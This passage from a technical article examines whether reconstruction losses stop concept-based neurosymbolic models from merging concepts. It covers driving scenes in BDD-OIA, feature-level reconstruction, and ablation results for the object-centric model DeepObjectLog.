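The incentive to draw a person in the way is even weaker because such cases are rare. Annotators gave a person in the way as a reason for stopping only 163 times, which is about 0.7 percent of the clips. Never drawing such a person would add less than a millionth to the error averaged over all the data.

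Real autoencoders have left pedestrians out of their reconstructions. *Baselines and a datasheet for the Cerema AWP dataset* (2018) describes a test on images of pedestrians in different weather. The networks easily learned the background and the weather, but the team could not get them to draw the pedestrians. *Improving Image Autoencoder Embeddings with Perceptual Loss* (2020) illustrates the cause with a pattern of stripes. A copy shifted sideways by one pixel has a larger pixel error than a plain gray square, although people would call the shifted copy more accurate.

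### Concepts with no picture of their own

Some of the 21 concepts do not correspond to any object. "Road clear" and "no lane on the left" describe absences, and "front car turning left" describes a movement that a single frame shows only indirectly. "Road clear" is the easiest of these to handle because the knowledge used by Marconato and colleagues makes it true exactly when there is no obstacle. If the model predicts the obstacles correctly, this rule determines whether the road is clear, so the reconstruction does not need to show it.

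The opposite problem is more serious. An average frame contains 8.0 pedestrians and 11.8 vehicles, and the decoder has to draw them all, although Xu and colleagues point out that only a few affect what the driver should do. Someone waiting on the sidewalk may look the same as someone stepping into the road, but only the second is a reason to stop.

To reconstruct a frame, the style variables must encode the bystanders, parked cars, buildings and weather. The concepts can contribute at most 21 bits to a frame that takes about 22 million bits to store uncompressed. Style variables that can encode eight pedestrians can also encode the one who matters, so they can bypass the concepts, as they can with digits.

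Proposition 6 also assumes that style is independent of the concepts, which isn't true of street scenes. Traffic lights stand at junctions, so a style variable that records only the road layout already contains information about whether there is a light.

### Benchmarks without a result

In their survey, Marconato and colleagues call reconstruction impractical for complex real-world inputs. They say a decoder for BDD-OIA may need bounding boxes and segmentation masks, which mark the pixels belonging to each object, because drawing a pedestrian requires separating the person from the background. The survey's August 2026 version lists reconstruction as not yet evaluated on BDD-OIA or on two families of synthetic tasks, Kandinsky and CLEVR. Those two show simple geometric shapes, so they would be a sensible next step between digits and traffic scenes.

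Andolfi and Giunchiglia tested their prototypes on BDD-OIA. With 126 labelled images, collapse fell from 0.82 to 0.35, but concept F1 rose only from 8 to 16 percent. They compared prototypes with reconstruction only on MNIST-EvenOdd. Their claim that reconstruction fails on harder tasks may well be right, but it is not based on that comparison.

### Reconstructing only the objects

One way around the pixel problem is for the model to cut out the region around each object and compute the loss only on those regions. A milder version keeps the whole frame but gives object pixels more weight. Multiplying the error on the 1,000-pixel pedestrian by about 920 would make it count as much as the rest of the frame. *TOGBench* (2026) applies this kind of weighting to a network that generates aerial images, where a uniform average weights small objects only by their area, however hard they are to predict.

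Some of the regions might come from BDD-100K, the collection from which BDD-OIA is drawn, which includes bounding boxes and object masks. A detector could find the rest, although the survey warns that detectors introduce noise. Boxes with labels such as "person" or "car" are already a kind of concept annotation, and the extractor could learn from those labels without a decoder. Even without labels, the shape of a box hints at its contents. A tall, narrow box probably contains a pedestrian and a wide one a car, so a decoder that receives the shape can guess what to draw without using the concept.

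Suppose the designer avoids this by scaling every region to the same size and decoding it from its own symbol and a small style code. Objects that look different then need different symbols, much as digits do when each has its own decoder. Using one symbol for both pedestrians and red lights would greatly increase the reconstruction error. But the cropped image of a person crossing the road may be indistinguishable from that of a person on the sidewalk, and using one symbol for both would not increase the error. Region reconstruction can therefore separate kinds of object without separating the reasons annotated in BDD-OIA. The model would still need a further step to infer which reasons apply from the objects and their positions.

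### Reconstructing features

Another option is to change what the loss compares. A network φ that has already learned to recognize images turns a picture into a list of features, and the loss becomes

‖φ(x) − φ(x̂)‖²,

where x̂ is the decoder's picture. Alternatively, the decoder can skip the picture and predict the features φ(x) directly. Either way, the model no longer has to match every leaf and paving stone.

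Reconstructing features gives a weaker guarantee. The proof of Proposition 6 relies on different concepts producing different inputs, but here they must produce different *features*, whatever the style. If φ gives the same features for a red light and a green one, merging the two concepts does not increase the loss, so training will not separate them.

This is a realistic worry for small details, such as the lit lamp of a distant traffic light. *Image-Based Detection of Modifications in Gas Pump PCBs with Deep Convolutional Autoencoders* (2022) used a feature loss to reconstruct images of circuit boards, and the reconstructions reproduced the larger structures but not details and textures.

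Reconstructing features may not fix the weighting either. Many networks describe an image in cells, and in the generator that *TOGBench* examines, each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels. A driving frame would have 3,600 such cells, and the pedestrian would touch between 8 and 15 of them, or 0.2 to 0.4 percent, which is modestly better than 0.1 percent of the pixels. Features that responded strongly to people, as a pedestrian detector's should, would help more, but such a detector is trained on labelled images of people.

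The experiment would be easy to run on BDD-OIA. The extractor that Marconato and colleagues used took 2,048 features from a pretrained object detector as input, so a decoder would only have to reconstruct those features rather than pixels. But if the style variables were large, the decoder could still reconstruct the features without using the concepts, and the features might not preserve all 21 concepts.

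### One code for each object

The survey's remark about isolating pedestrians assumes that somebody must provide the boxes. Object-centric models are designed to find the objects without being given boxes. One example is DeepObjectLog, which Stefano Colamonaco and two co-authors present in *Neurosymbolic Object-Centric Learning with Distant Supervision*. Its slots compete for parts of the image through an attention mechanism. For each slot sᵢ, one small network estimates the probability βᵢ that it contains an object, and another estimates the object's class. The program then sums the probabilities of all assignments of objects and classes that give the label.

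Write h for the encoder's summary of the whole image. Training maximizes

log p(y|s,β) + log p(x|s,β) + log p(h).

The first term scores the label, the second scores the reconstruction, and the third keeps the numbers in h small. Before decoding, the model multiplies each slot by its βᵢ, so a slot that the program treats as empty sends the decoder almost nothing. The label and the picture must therefore agree on which slots contain objects, but not on the objects' classes, because the decoder never receives the class.

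The main test uses images with up to three handwritten digits at unknown positions, labelled only with their sum. The table shows accuracy in percent for the full model and four altered versions, on digit combinations that occurred in training and on new ones. The concept score counts an image as correct only if the model correctly predicts whether each slot contains an object and, if so, which digit it is.

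| Version | Sum, seen | Sum, new | Concepts, seen | Concepts, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 94.3 | 90.0 | 85.2 | 65.5 |
| No reconstruction | 95.8 | 89.6 | 64.6 | 52.2 |
| Simpler slot attention | 76.9 | 71.7 | 30.7 | 5.7 |
| "No object" as an extra class | 93.5 | 64.1 | 15.1 | 20.5 |
| Classifier ignores βᵢ | 92.5 | 81.8 | 66.8 | 41.2 |

Unlike the decoders on MNIST-EvenOdd, this decoder clearly improved the concepts without concept labels. It added about 20 points on seen combinations and hardly changed the accuracy of the sums. The 13-point gain on new combinations is less certain because the version without reconstruction had a standard deviation of nearly 12 points.

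The gain probably did not come from keeping different digits apart, though. Some training images contain a single digit and are labeled with that digit, so the sums already do much to fix which name goes with which digit. But the sums can't reveal a 0, which adds nothing whether or not the model detects it. If all digits are equally common, 27 percent of three-digit images contain at least one 0. Across all images, the share is 14 percent if those with zero, one, two and three digits are equally frequent. So ignoring every 0 could account for most or all of a 20-point loss. Colamonaco and colleagues also credit reconstruction with making the model recognize a 0 as an object. The published score does not distinguish missed objects from misread ones.

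The last three versions in the table kept the reconstruction term, but their concept scores on seen combinations fell to between 15 and 67 percent. How the model finds and classifies objects evidently matters at least as much as whether it reconstructs them.

In a second task, each image shows playing cards from five ranks and is labelled with a poker hand, such as a pair. The rules depend only on which cards have the same rank, so all 120 ways of naming the ranks fit the labels equally well. DeepObjectLog identified 97.9 percent of the hands but scored 32.0 percent on the concepts, despite its decoder. Labelling the cards in a random 1 percent of the training images raised the concept score to 99.6 percent.

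The evidence from more complicated scenes is thinner. In one task, the label is the total number of objects in two CLEVR images. The model counted the objects in single images with 96.3 percent accuracy, but this task has no classes to merge. Colamonaco and colleagues also used COCOLogic, a set of photographs of everyday scenes in ten categories, which are defined by rules about the objects each scene contains. For these photographs, DeepObjectLog builds on DINOSAUR, an object-centric model that reconstructs the features of a pretrained network instead of pixels. They report non-trivial concept accuracy without object labels, but they did not repeat the test without reconstruction, so the decoder's contribution is unknown.

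To penalize merging, a designer could replace the slot vector with the object's class symbol and a style code that does not identify the class. But the pedestrian would still make up only 0.1 percent of the picture, and a model with few slots might use them all for cars, road and sky. Adding slots also slows the model. With exact reasoning, DeepObjectLog processed fewer than one batch of 64 digit images per second once there were ten objects. A neural approximation of the logic processed 1.2 batches per second with 20 objects, about the number of pedestrians and vehicles in an average BDD-OIA frame.
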